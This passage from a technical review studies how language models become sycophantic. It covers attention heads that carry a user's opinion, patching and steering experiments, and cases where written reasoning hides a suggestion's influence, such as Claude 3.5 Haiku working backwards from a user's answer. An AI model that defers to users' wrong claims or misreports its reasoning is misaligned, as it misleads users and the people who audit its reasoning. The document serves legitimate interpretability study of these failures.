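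The opinion heads exist before instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version, using the bare assertion "The answer is (B)" because a base model has no convention that "I" means the user. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models. The Instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average recovery of 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. The answer-retrieval heads hardly differed (0.118 and 0.117).

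In the same two models, Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect size for the claim share after instruction tuning. This doesn't contradict the patching result, because the effect size measures how the claim share differs between sycophantic and resistant answers within a model. But someone who used it to judge what instruction tuning does would miss the stronger opinion signal.

### Opinions that share no words with the answer

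The letter in "(B)" may score high because the model copies it. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write descriptions of the wrong options. Instead of giving the letter, the user now says, for example, that they believe the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", with no mention of hydrogen or B. The researchers checked every description for the option's letter and for shared content words, and dropped a question if the overlap remained after two rewrites.

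They repeated the patching with these descriptions and three other formats. The table gives results for Llama. The correlation is between the early heads' recovery scores in the two formats.

| Format | Compared with | Correlation | Shared heads among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion describes the answer | Opinion names a letter | 0.86 | 8 |
| Trivia question without options | Opinion names a letter | 0.85 | 8 |
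| Opinion comes after the model's first answer | Opinion names a letter | 0.73 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" with no alternative | Opinion comes after the model's first answer | 0.27 | 4 |

Mostly the same attention heads carry an opinion whether it names a letter or describes an answer, so the effect can't come only from copying a letter. None of Llama's ten opinion heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

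Chen and colleagues think that an opinion head carries a reference to the user's preferred option, and that later heads turn this reference into an answer. They tested this by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying an answer-retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, as we would expect if the output mostly points to something in its own prompt. Because there was still some effect, the output may also carry some of the answer itself.

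Repeating the answer's words can still make an opinion more effective. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) tested four models with short passages that argue for a wrong answer. Replacing the answer's name in the passages with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, reduced how often they produced wrong answers from 34–63% of the time, depending on the model, to 21–39%. Some of this drop may occur because the model has to work out who the description refers to.

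These description prompts would be a good test for token scores because the opinion changes the answer even though the prompt doesn't assert a letter. A rule that gives all the credit to the asserted letter therefore can't be applied. An attribution method would have to find the responsible words in a description with a median length of ten words, and researchers could check its ranking by replacing those words.

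### Pushback without an alternative

Pushback such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" relies on a largely different set of heads from a stated opinion. The two sets of ten share four heads, far more than the 0.2 or so expected on average if both were drawn at random from Llama's 544 early heads. Some overlap is unsurprising, because the opinion also began "I don't think that's right".

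Some heads had a negative recovery score when the user proposed an answer and a positive one after pushback. Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a head's output. They found that several of these heads strongly encoded the original correct answer after the pushback, and they conclude that the heads suppress that answer. The probes alone can't establish this, because the model's first answer is now part of the conversation and a head could encode it just by attending to it. The patching result makes suppression more plausible, since restoring the heads' earlier output brings back the correct answer. Measuring how each head's output changes the correct answer's logit would be a more direct test.

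The same score on the user's words can therefore come from different mechanisms. A score of 3 on the answer margin could mean that the words raised the wrong letter's logit by 3 or lowered the correct letter's by 3. Keeping separate signed scores for the two letters would distinguish these cases, though it wouldn't identify the heads involved.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, discussed earlier, also examined pushback, in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. It used probes that predict whether a reply is sycophantic to choose attention heads, then tested those heads by steering them. Steering lowered the share of correct answers that flipped, from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Probes on Gemma's feed-forward networks reached 97% accuracy, but steering with them didn't lower the share, which was 43.9%. A component can contain information about sycophancy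 without being a useful place to steer, so a probe's accuracy, like a token's score, needs a causal test.

The study measured the attention of the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate probes while the model was already writing its apology and second answer. Their focus on the user's doubt and on the apology may therefore only reflect what the heads do once the model has started apologizing. It doesn't show that the user's words caused the apology.

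### Persuasion that acts through the answer options

Sun and colleagues measured how much patching each head raised the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, a single head in layer 17 raised it by 47 percentage points on average, and the next best head by 12. Patching only the layer 17 head's attention weights, which determine where it reads from, still raised it by 42 points. They conclude that this "decision head" copies whichever option it attends to, and that persuasion changes which option it attends to. Chen and colleagues also saw answer retrieval begin at layer 17 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

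The two studies differ on how the user's words reach this stage. Sun and colleagues found that earlier heads attend to the persuasive passage and change the states at the answer-option positions, which redirects the decision head. In Chen and colleagues' account, the opinion first moves to the last position.

Prompt order might explain the difference. Sun and colleagues put the passage before the options. These models only carry information forwards, so text after the options can't change the states at their positions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of the base and Instruct models, the opinion came after the options, so it had to take another route. Placing the same opinion before the options and then after them, and patching both sets of positions each time, would test whether order decides the route. The same words could have similar attribution scores in both prompts, even if the routes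 differed.

Chen and colleagues object that Sun and colleagues trace the earlier stage only to a band of layers, not to individual heads. But Sun and colleagues report in their appendix that they patched eight earlier heads together in each model. This closed 12% to 72% of the gap between the two prompts in the probability of the correct answer, depending on the model and the direction of the patch.

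That experiment also comes closest to tracing the effect of particular words. Its two prompts were identical except that one named the wrong answer and the other used a phrase such as "a person" instead, so any effect of the patch must come from the name. But the researchers kept only replacements after which the model answered correctly, so the result can't show how often the name determines the model's answer.

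The decision heads aren't specific to persuasion. Sun and colleagues gave the models questions that the prompt left ambiguous, then added evidence that settled them. The same Llama head again had the largest effect, and patching it produced the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 cases. Like the weights that Shapira and colleagues pruned, this head seems to contribute to warranted changes of answer as well as mistaken ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their opinion heads also carry an answer from a textbook.

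### Whether authority erases the correct answer

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* placed hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B" after medical questions. Hints attributed to the physician lowered accuracy the most, to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and hints attributed to a first-year medical student lowered it the least. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of expertise, and the paper suggests this is because their users described their own competence, often in a field unrelated to the question.

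With the logit lens, the hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin at these layers in the same models. Wang and colleagues also found that later layers are where opinions override what the model has learned. The authority study infers that the hint has no measurable effect before the answers cross over. Chen and colleagues' patching suggests that the hint could have an earlier effect that the logit lens can't detect.

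The study also argues that a hint from an authority erases information about the correct answer inside the model. It trained probes on neutral prompts to predict the correct letter from the last position's state, then applied them to biased prompts. On questions where a physician's hint had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

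This is weak evidence of erasure. When the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a probe may learn to detect the upcoming output. When the hint changes the output to B, such a probe wrongly predicts B, even if the model still represents the correct answer at other positions. Sun and colleagues' attention result suggests that the model can still represent the correct answer there. Redirecting one head's attention restored much of the correct answer's probability, even though the information at the option positions still came from the persuaded run.

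Another experiment in the authority study amounts to activation patching. For each question, the researchers subtracted the last position's state without the hint from its state with the hint, then added the difference to the state without the hint, which exactly reproduces the hinted state. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter, so most of the hint's effect had reached the last position by that point.

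Adding the difference averaged over all questions flipped at most 7%. The study's interpretation is that the authority signal depends on the question, which fits Chen and colleagues' idea of a reference to an option. A simpler explanation is that, if the hints named different letters on different questions, the parts of the signal that favour A, B, C and D would largely cancel in the average.

### What a patching result depends on

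A patch reverses whatever differs between the two prompts, so which heads stand out depends on the prompts chosen. Removing "I believe the answer is (B)" removes a letter, a first-person belief and several tokens. Changing B to C would isolate heads that respond to which option the user prefers. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, contrasts correct with incorrect opinions and finds heads that sycophancy shares with lying. Chen and colleagues argue that these heads probably reflect whether a statement is true, since both prompts contain an opinion.

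Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that conclusions could also depend on the metric and on how the contrast prompt was constructed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that would suit work on sycophancy. The intended patch has to do better than patching randomly chosen heads, and better than patching from a prompt with the same structure but unrelated tokens.

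Heads can also interact, as the two experts' claims did. In Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues found that patching one decision head raised the correct answer's probability by 28 points and patching another raised it by 36, but patching both raised it by 80, more than the sum of the separate effects. If two heads carried the same opinion, patching either one alone might have no effect. Other heads may also compensate for a patched one, so a low score doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

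Most of these results come from questions on which the model changed its answer to match the stated opinion. Chen and colleagues chose the wrong option that shifted each answer most, and in their main format, stating it as an opinion flipped Llama's answer on 32.8% of the questions it could answer correctly. Sun and colleagues kept 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs for their main patching experiments on Llama. For pushback in Gemma, Chen and colleagues had 12 usable questions, too few to analyse. We therefore know little about what happens inside these models when a stated opinion does not change their answer.

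The models are also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Patching each head takes a separate run, which means 1,024 runs per question in Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey found this impractical on the available hardware for models of 32 billion parameters or more. Larger models may spread an opinion over more heads or use different routes.

Researchers could combine patching with edited prompts to trace how a single word affects the answer. They could change "believe" to "suspect", measure the change in the margin, then repeat the edit while holding the opinion heads at their original outputs. If the margin no longer changed, the word's effect would depend on those heads. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they held the decision heads' attention fixed during their earlier patches. This suppressed the changes in the answers.

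## Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a user's stated belief can influence the answer in two ways. The sentence "I believe the answer is (B)" may directly affect which letter the model chooses. It may also lead the model to write "Hydrogen fits best" in its reasoning, which then leads it to choose B.

If we attribute the final letter to the prompt alone, we capture only the stated belief's direct effect on the answer and miss its effect through the written reasoning. By the time the model answers, that reasoning is part of the input and receives part of the attribution score. Gradients can't recover the indirect effect, because the model picks each reasoning token before feeding it back in as input. A tiny change to the belief's embedding almost never changes which token the model picks, so no gradient passes through that choice.

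Suppose the belief supplies 0.05 of the answer's score directly and one reasoning sentence supplies 0.80. If 0.60 of that sentence's own score comes from the belief, the belief's combined share is $0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.53$. The table also gives the question's shares.

| Score being divided | Belief | Question | Reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
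| Answer, direct shares | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Answer, including the route through the sentence | 0.53 | 0.47 | – |

Someone who looked only at the direct shares of the prompt would think the question mattered three times as much as the belief.

### Composing scores along a graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, automate this calculation with a method called CAGE. It works in three steps:

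1. Use an ordinary attribution method to score every earlier token, in the prompt and in the reasoning, for its part in each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest, so that the scores behind each generated token add up to 1.
3. Treat these shares as links from earlier tokens to later ones. For each prompt token, multiply the shares along every route to the answer and add up the results.

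If the matrix $A$ holds the shares, $A^2$ covers routes with two links, $A^3$ covers routes with three, and so on. The total is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum has finitely many terms because links only point forwards, and the prompt tokens' combined shares still add up to 1.

In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences, usually by averaging their token scores. They tested five attribution methods with and without CAGE on Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were answering multi-step questions about a passage (MorehopQA), listing three of nine statements from Wikipedia (Facts), and solving arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences (Math). They compared the scores using deletion curves, removing sentences from the prompt. On MorehopQA and Facts, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons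 on the two larger models, by 11% on average and 30% at most.

The gains for integrated gradients were smaller, between 2% and 13%. The choice of attribution method often mattered more than the graph. For example, with Llama on MorehopQA, CAGE improved integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 on one of the two measures, where lower is better, but replacing each sentence and recording the effect scored 0.341 without CAGE. On Math, Walker and Ewetz also checked whether the scores covered all the sentences needed for the calculation. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and its three losses were small and all involved integrated gradients.

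None of these tasks includes a stated belief. The deletion test also keeps the model's original output and measures how likely it remains, so it doesn't show what the model would have written without the removed sentences. For a stated belief, the change in what the model writes may be the most important effect.

### What multiplying shares leaves out

CAGE drops all negative links. Suppose the belief makes the model less likely to write "Helium has two protons", and that sentence makes B less likely. The belief then makes B more likely by making an argument against it less likely, but both links are negative, so CAGE drops them. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry useful information, but they drop them because multiplying them along the graph made signs flip and values explode. When they allowed raw scores in a test on 100 prompts, the results got clearly worse for sentence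 replacement (from 0.186 to 0.214) but hardly changed for attention multiplied by integrated gradients (from 0.351 to 0.354).

Multiplying shares also assumes that the words the belief explains in a sentence are the ones that affect the answer. If the model writes "You suggested B, and hydrogen is indeed the lightest element", the belief may explain the opening words while the question explains the rest. Averaging over the sentence would credit the belief for both parts.

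The combined share of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that deleting the belief would remove 53% of the answer margin. Without the belief, the model would write different reasoning, and either the belief or the biased reasoning might be enough to produce B. We can measure these effects by generating reasoning with and without the belief, then pairing each text with both prompts. The margins below are invented:

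| | Belief in the prompt | Belief removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written with the belief | 2 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning written without it | −2 | −3 |

Deleting the belief but keeping the biased reasoning lowers the margin by only 0.5, and the model still answers B. Letting the model also rewrite its reasoning lowers the margin by 5. An auditor who edited the prompt without regenerating the reasoning would badly underestimate the belief's effect. Because models usually sample their reasoning at random, the comparison needs several samples of reasoning written with the belief in the prompt and several written without it.

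### Finding the sentence where the answer turns

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) look for the sentences that commit a model to the user's wrong answer. They study Falcon-H1R and three Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt is a conversation in which the user shares a worry or a personal story, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko and colleagues keep only questions that the model gets right in more than half of ten neutral attempts.

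To test a sentence, researchers cut the reasoning off just before it and have the model finish 20 times, then do the same with the sentence included. If 16 of the 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and only 4 with it, the sentence lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points. A sentence is called a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 points, and a correct anchor if it raises accuracy by at least 50. The test measures the effect of replacing the sentence with whatever the model would otherwise have written, so the text stays natural.

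In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. They later ask which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggest tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. The fifth sentence of its reasoning mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer, which moves the answer margin from −5.4 to 2.4. An attribution of the final answer might give most of the credit to this sentence, although its content comes from a story the user told several turns earlier. Duszenko and colleagues say the model has committed to the wrong answer at this point, but the next sentence brings the margin back to about zero.

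The study uses more than 200,000 continuations. The 509 conversations with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at about 20 sentences each and 20 continuations per sentence, would account for all of them, and the paper gives no separate counts for the other models. In the Llama model, 87% of sycophantic traces and 13% of correct ones contained an anchor. Part of this difference arises because a model that usually starts out right has to lose a lot of accuracy at some point to end up wrong, but has little room to gain 50 points on the way to a correct answer.

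Duszenko and colleagues also trained probes to recognise anchors from the model's internal state at the end of a sentence. The probes distinguished sycophantic from correct anchors with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, depending on the model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. Internal states weren't always more informative than the text. With a lower threshold of 20 points, the probe scored 15 points higher than a word-based classifier in Llama but 9 points lower in Falcon.

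The probes may partly detect which conversation a sentence comes from rather than whether it is an anchor. The paper describes random splits into training and test data, but doesn't say whether all sentences from one conversation were kept in the same split. With a threshold of 10 points, two answers out of 20 are enough to make a sentence an anchor, which can easily happen by chance. The Llama probe still reached 93% accuracy at this threshold, which is surprisingly high for such noisy labels.

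### How early the answer is settled

Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during generation and that the prompt does not determine it. Their probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the end of the anchor. Most of the rise within the last 30 tokens came just before the end of the anchor.

This shows that sycophancy becomes easier to detect during the reasoning, but the build-up may be short. Sycophantic anchors cluster between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning, or within the first three sentences of a 20-sentence trace. In three of the four models, the probe also performed well above chance before the reasoning began. A linear probe can miss information the model contains, so a weak result at the end of the prompt doesn't prove that the answer is still undetermined.

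Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a nonlinear probe and found more information at that point. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A", and compared the answers. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen switch a higher score than a randomly chosen non-switch, so guessing would score 50%. The probe might detect that the model is unsure about the question, which would make a switch more likely even if the model had not yet chosen the hinted answer.

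The two studies also generate text differently. Mirtaheri and Belkin always take the most likely next token, so the prompt determines both the reasoning and the answer, and the probe only tests how well we can predict that answer early. Duszenko and colleagues sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to either answer.

With random sampling, a belief stated in the prompt can be necessary for a wrong answer without determining it before the model starts reasoning. Suppose the model answers B in none of 20 runs on the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 on the biased one. After it writes "Hydrogen fits best", it answers B in 18 of 20 continuations. Removing the belief prevents every B, but even with the belief, the model was more likely to answer D when it finished reading the prompt. The belief raises the rate of B by 40 percentage points, and the sentence raises it by another 50. A score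 computed from one sycophantic trace can't show that most runs on the same prompt would have ended correctly.

The hint can also have a separate effect late in the reasoning. With Qwen on MMLU, Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe on the states in one middle layer to identify the option an expert had endorsed. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance midway, and 95% at the end, even though they kept only traces that did not mention the hint. The model may therefore retrieve the expert's claim from the prompt shortly before it answers. But in Qwen and Gemma, the hinted option was also easy to recover when the model rejected it, so its presence in the states doesn't prove that it influenced the answer.

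### Working backwards from the user's answer

A model's written reasoning often gives no sign that the user's suggestion affected the answer. Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and found that their written reasoning didn't always mention using them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, because any written account of a model's parallel computation has to be selective. That is a fair defence, but an auditor who relies on the reasoning may still miss the suggestion's effect.

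Anthropic researchers traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The user asked the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 could look like ordinary rounding.

The researchers traced the source of the 0.8 with a method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and draws a graph of its internal features. This graph shows steps within the computation of a single token, whereas CAGE links tokens to one another. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 combined into 4/5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a step that would justify it.

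The researchers checked this by suppressing groups of features in the graph. The features that depended on them became less active, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the number in the prompt, and the reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, it reached the correct answer regardless of the suggestion.

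The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the user's 4, because the method doesn't trace what determines which tokens the attention heads attend to. The model may also do calculations that the graph misses. The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find, so the example doesn't show how well such graphs would reveal the influence of a belief that nobody suspected.

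## Using attributed tokens to reduce sycophancy

If a few tokens push a model towards an expert's wrong answer, a developer could measure how they change the model's internal state and apply the opposite change. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with the tokens that integrated gradients scored highest. They built one steering vector per model in advance and added it to the model's internal state whenever it answered. This method leaves the weights unchanged, and new prompts need no attribution.

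The procedure has five steps:

1. Score the tokens of each prompt in a small sample and pick the five highest.
2. Replace those five tokens with padding and run the model on both versions of the prompt.
3. At one chosen layer, subtract the internal state without the five tokens from the state with them.
4. Average these differences over the sycophantic answers to get a vector $v$.
5. On a new prompt, add $v$ to the state $h$ with some strength $\lambda$, then rescale the result to the original length:

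$$\tilde h = (h+\lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\lambda v\rVert}.$$

Rescaling restores the state's original length but not its original direction. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (1, -1)$ and the strength is 5, the sum is $(8, -1)$, which rescales to about $(5.0, -0.6)$. The length is still 5, but the state has turned by about 60 degrees. At very high strengths, the state points nearly along $v$ whatever the prompt was, so the model might give every question the same answer.

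### The original method

Nguyen and colleagues adapted this procedure from *GrAInS*, which attributes the model's preference for a good response over a bad one to input tokens. *GrAInS* takes the three tokens that most favour each response, replaces each set separately, and records how the state at the last position changes. Over 50 examples, it finds the main direction of change (the first principal component) for each set, $v^+$ for the good tokens and $v^-$ for the bad ones. The steering vector is $v^+ - v^-$. A principal component has no inherent sign, so this formula only works if the software orients both components consistently.

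*GrAInS* steers the model at every layer and token position. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 34.2% to 47.4% and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 51.4% to 59.9%. The paper also reports two controls relevant to sycophancy.

One control checks for damage to other abilities. Llama's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 69.3% to 69.2%. Contrastive activation addition, a common method that averages the difference between states for desired and undesired responses, lowered it to 51.5%. The other control builds the vector from different tokens:

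| Tokens used to build Llama's vector | TruthfulQA | FaithEval (answering from a given text) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 68.0% |
| Random tokens | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| Highest plain gradients | 41.7% | 69.1% |
| Highest SmoothGrad scores | 45.1% | 71.1% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 47.4% | 70.9% |

Randomly chosen tokens produced about a third of the gain on TruthfulQA and none on FaithEval, so the choice of tokens mattered. Removing the tokens that favoured the bad response also increased the preference for the good one, as their scores predicted. These results support using the scores to choose groups of tokens, but none of the tasks measures sycophancy.

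### Lower sycophancy in all 30 configurations

In the study of expert claims, steering lowered the sycophancy rate in every combination of model and prompt layout, from an average of 68% to 38%.

| Model | Layer and strength | Rate on the tuning sample | Largest drop | Range after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24, 5 | 18.3% | 76.8% → 25.6% | 25–32% |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 28, 7 | 22.5% | 62.2% → 37.8% | 24–48% |
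| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 24, 5 | 15.0% | 96.1% → 25.1% | 25–55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28, 7 | 25.0% | 80.6% → 54.4% | 33–63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28, 7 | 13.3% | 83.4% → 24.7% | 24–59% |

For each model, Nguyen and colleagues tried 20 combinations of layer and strength on 72 samples and kept the one with the lowest sycophancy rate. The samples came from the 285 evaluation questions, and the search used vectors built from the same samples. The overlap covers 8% of the evaluation prompts if a sample is one prompt, or 25% if it is a question with all three claims. It may flatter the results a little but can't account for drops of 50 points. (Most of the tuning rates don't match any whole number of answers out of 72, so the description of the sample may be incomplete.)

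Directions computed from small samples can seem to work but fail on new questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives in to pushback from cases where it holds firm. With 52 cases from 13 questions, they found one with an AUC of 0.81, but it scored 0.53, close to chance, on questions left out of the calculation. With more data, the best result on left-out questions was 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a direction where one existed. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and faced pushback instead of an expert's claim, so a useful direction may still exist in the larger models. Still, the result is a good reason to tune on separate questions, as *GrAInS* did.

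Nguyen and colleagues also report that steering reduces sycophancy most where it was most frequent, with a correlation of 0.75 between the original rate and the drop. The drop is the original rate minus the steered rate, so the two are bound to correlate. Given how much the original and steered rates each vary, the correlation would be about 0.8 even if the two rates were unrelated.

### What a rate of 25% could mean

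Three configurations share the lowest steered rate, 24.3%, and at least nine fall between 24% and 26%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as the models converging on a similar internal state in which they largely stop deferring to authority. However, we would also expect a rate of 25% from a model that had stopped answering the questions.

A model that guesses at random among four letters matches the expert's claim 25% of the time. A model that always answers A also matches it 25% of the time if A is right on a quarter of the questions. The expert claims each wrong letter once per question, so this model matches one of the three claims when A is wrong and none when A is right, which gives a rate of $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac13$.

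A model that ignored the expert and kept its knowledge would do much better, since its rate would be a third of its error rate. *GrAInS* reports 69% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU (with five worked examples in the prompt), which would make the rate about 10%. The table compares this with three other ways the steered model could behave.

| Behaviour after steering | Answers matching the false claim | Correct answers |
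|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert and gives its own answer | 10% | 69% |
| Follows the expert on 16% of prompts, otherwise gives its own answer | 25% | 58% |
| Always gives the same letter | 25% | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% |

The second row would be a real success, and the last two would mean steering had broken the model. The sycophancy rate is the same in all three rows, and the study doesn't appear to report accuracy after steering.

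The exact counts make the third row worth checking. A rate of 24.3% is 208 matching answers out of 855. The four one-expert layouts of Llama-3.0-8B have 208, 208, 210 and 211 matches after steering, and two layouts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 208 and 211. Random guessing would make these counts vary by about 13. A model that always gave the same letter would match exactly 208 claims if that letter were correct on 77 of the 285 questions. Counting the correct answers by letter would show whether such a letter exists.

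Models favour particular letters. According to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), two Falcon models with near-chance accuracy on MMLU almost never chose D when it was correct. Steering vectors can pick up such preferences too. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector's effect often depended on whether A or B marked the target answer. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began retrieving its answer at layer 17, so a vector added at layer 28, one of the layers chosen here, may mostly change which letter the model outputs.

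The test format would also hide a breakdown, because a forced choice among four letters always produces a valid answer, even from a badly disrupted model. When *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it wrote free text, fewer than 68% of replies were still valid at the highest steering strength.

Some of the results do not fit this explanation. In half of the configurations, the steered rate stays above a third. A model that ignored the claim could not have a rate that high, so these models still followed the expert on some prompts. The tuning rates of 13.3% and 15.0% are also lower than guessing would usually produce, although each is the best of 20 attempts. Steering may have reduced deference in some configurations and damaged the model in others.

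### The direction of the vector

The sign of the vector is also unclear. Step 3 subtracts the state without the influential tokens from the state with them, so for a sycophantic answer the difference points towards the effect of those tokens. The printed formula appears to add this vector, which we expect to increase sycophancy. *GrAInS* subtracts the corresponding direction.

This may be a slip in the notation. According to the abstract, the vector uses tokens from both sycophantic and resistant answers, and subtracting the sycophantic average from the resistant one would give the expected sign. Alternatively, a large enough vector may disrupt the model in either direction. Steering is less likely to have worked backwards by chance. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors often have the opposite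 of the intended effect on individual prompts, but the average effect was in the intended direction for all seven prompt types they tried. Running the experiment with the sign reversed would help distinguish these explanations. If both signs bring the rate down to 25%, the drop doesn't depend on the vector's direction.

### Controls that would decide

Most of the other controls need only a few more forward passes:

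| Control | Expected if steering reduces deference | Expected if it disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral prompts | close to the unsteered accuracy | falls towards 25% |
| Letters the steered model gives | close to the spread of correct answers | often concentrated on one or two letters |
| Vector from five random tokens, at equal length | smaller drop in sycophancy | similar drop |
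| Expert endorses the correct answer | accuracy stays high | accuracy falls towards 25% |

Chen and colleagues ran the first of these checks when they ablated opinion heads.

Testing with correct claims can also show whether a model has become contrary while keeping its knowledge. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* steered a model with the difference between its average internal states when disagreeing and when agreeing. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell from 93% to about 10%. But agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, also fell by 14% to 20%, depending on which items the paper counts. The model's internal states distinguished sycophantic agreement from agreement with correct statements, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. A test that uses only false claims can't detect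 this contrariness or the loss of useful updating that Shapira and colleagues found after pruning.

Even if steering passed all these tests, the drop in sycophancy alone wouldn't show that the five tokens had caused the sycophantic answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge, not built from sycophantic answers. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, vectors for doubting or scrutinising roles reduced sycophancy by 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector, and preserved accuracy when the user was right.

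A vector made by replacing the expert's whole claim with padding would test the attribution scores more strictly than one made from random tokens. Making it requires no gradients, only the position of the claim in the prompt. If it reduced sycophancy as much as the five-token vector with the same loss of accuracy, developers would have no reason to compute the scores for this purpose.
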